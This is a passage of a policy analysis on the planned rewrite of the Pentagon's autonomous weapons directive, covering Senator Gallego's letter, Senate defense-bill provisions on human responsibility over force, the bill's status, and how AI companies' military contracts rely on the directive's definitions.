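On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned rewrite. He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June (Gallego 2026). He wanted to know how the new version would prevent friendly fire, what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff assigned to civilian harm.

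The letter makes a humanitarian argument for caution and also a practical one, which even an official indifferent to the ethics of autonomous weapons should take seriously. American forces depend on other countries for bases and overflight rights, which a government might withdraw if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. Gallego warned that an adversary could try to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too hastily.

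None of the questions is about whether the update will keep the limit to materiel targets. The first comes closest, since it covers friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. But a weapon that avoids friendly troops can still select enemy soldiers without an operator.

Gallego told NOTUS the following week that Hegseth's office had not replied, though the deadline had not passed. DefenseScoop, which obtained the letter, noted in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

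A Defense Department official gave NOTUS a general assurance that established policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and said the directive maintains that an operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This may be accurate about current practice, but the directive contains no such requirement, and Colonel Pelini made the same mistake in 2021. The mistake matters more now because a rewrite of the directive could omit a human-in-the-loop requirement and officials could truthfully say they had removed nothing.

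### The Senate's provisions

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting some of the rules into law through its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June and approved by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow the bill by Senators Coons and Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the base text. They also include substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

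Kelly's stand-alone version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), dates from 4 June, the day before Trump signed the memorandum. The committee's draft reuses the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" from its title. The draft would require the department to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require its systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

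O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the ordered rewrite by preventing the department from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A statute would prevail over a conflicting directive, but the quoted language does not require an operator to select each target, even when the target is a person. A commander who switches on the sentry gun could accept ultimate responsibility for everyone it shoots without having seen any of them.

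The more specific requirements would probably have a greater effect. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. The 2023 version of the directive lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises. Depending on the final wording, the Senate text could prevent such approvals, or at least make it hard to field a drone that searches for targets after jamming has cut it off from its operator.

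The department would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, much as Gubrud proposed for human decisions. If a drone killed a farmer it had misidentified as a mortar crewman, investigators could check what its sensors had detected and why its software had classified the farmer as a target. A separate repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

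NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the standard to planning software, which the directive may not cover, but the bill does not specify what this judgment would involve, so it would write a vague phrase from the directive into law. The committee's draft bans the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but contains no comparable ban on selecting people as targets. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI.

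The draft would also write the directive's review process into law. This could stop the Pentagon from abolishing senior review, but whether it would preserve the limit on human targets depends on how the final law treats the exemptions. If Congress required the review but let the Pentagon decide which weapons are exempt, the Pentagon could still exempt a gun that selects people.

Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about an update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress "could make a difference" with a law on the central role of humans in decisions to use force. These views are compatible, because wanting weapons to be reliable doesn't settle whether a reliable weapon should choose which people to shoot.

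The main argument against a statute is that it would be harder to correct than a directive. Rounds's point about outdated policies applies more strongly to a law, especially one with technical definitions. A short rule requiring an operator to select any person a weapon attacks would probably become outdated more slowly than a list of design features, though it would give commanders less flexibility in an emergency.

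The Senate text would make the director of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With that cut, the office would probably struggle to take on more testing of weapons whose behavior is unusually hard to predict.

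### Where the defense bill stands

The Senate provisions have met resistance for reasons that have little to do with autonomous weapons. Kelly supported the bill's AI provisions but voted against it in committee, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in mid-July over the war. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, under a rule that attached a contentious voting bill to it (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

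The watchdog group POGO has since described the bill as "almost done" in an undated analysis, but indirect evidence suggests that it had not become law by the end of November. The Senate version would create a new combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo of 30 November that still contained plans in case Congress did not pass legislation for such a command. The Senate's wording on human responsibility should therefore be treated as a proposal, which negotiators could change or drop.

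### AI companies' contracts

Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon can set conditions on its use, which has given the directive an unexpected role in commercial contracts. A company that wants to forbid the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons has to define that use, and the directive supplies a definition. Just Security notes that the directive's definitions entered the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which was partly over the use of Claude in such weapons.

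A contract can also adopt the government's limits instead of setting its own. For example, OpenAI's published terms for its work with the department forbid using its models to direct autonomous weapons where policy "requires human control". This restriction can be no stronger than the policy it refers to.

The 2023 version of the directive requires weapons to allow for human judgment but does not require human control. Suppose the Army wanted to use an OpenAI model to select targets for its sentry gun. The directive would stop the Army from fielding the gun until the reviewers approved it, but not because the gun lacked human control. Once they approved it, the directive would let the gun select human targets by itself. The contract clause would add a restriction only if some other law or policy required an operator to be in control.

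A contract could cite the 2023 version of the directive by date, so that a later revision would not weaken the company's terms, but the contract would still have the same gap. A clause forbidding the use of a model in any weapon that attacks people no operator has selected would be stronger, because it would apply even after senior approval or a waiver.

The June memorandum makes stronger clauses riskier for a company. It directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against its policies. Exceptions may last no more than a year.

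The memorandum does not expressly forbid a company to limit how the military uses its model, but the company would have difficulty enforcing such a limit. If it discovered that the Army had put its model in an unauthorized weapon, the obvious remedy would be to cut off access, but contracts under the memorandum are meant to prevent that. The company could still sue or decline to renew the contract, but neither would immediately stop the Army from using the weapon. The memorandum also favors buying from several suppliers, so the Army might switch to another company's model.

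Even a well-enforced ban on use in autonomous weapons would not cover how the military reportedly already uses these models. According to NOTUS, Claude and ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. If people approved those targets, the weapons were not autonomous under the directive, no matter how brief each review was. A company that objects to this use would need a separate limit on target recommendations, because the directive does not contain one.
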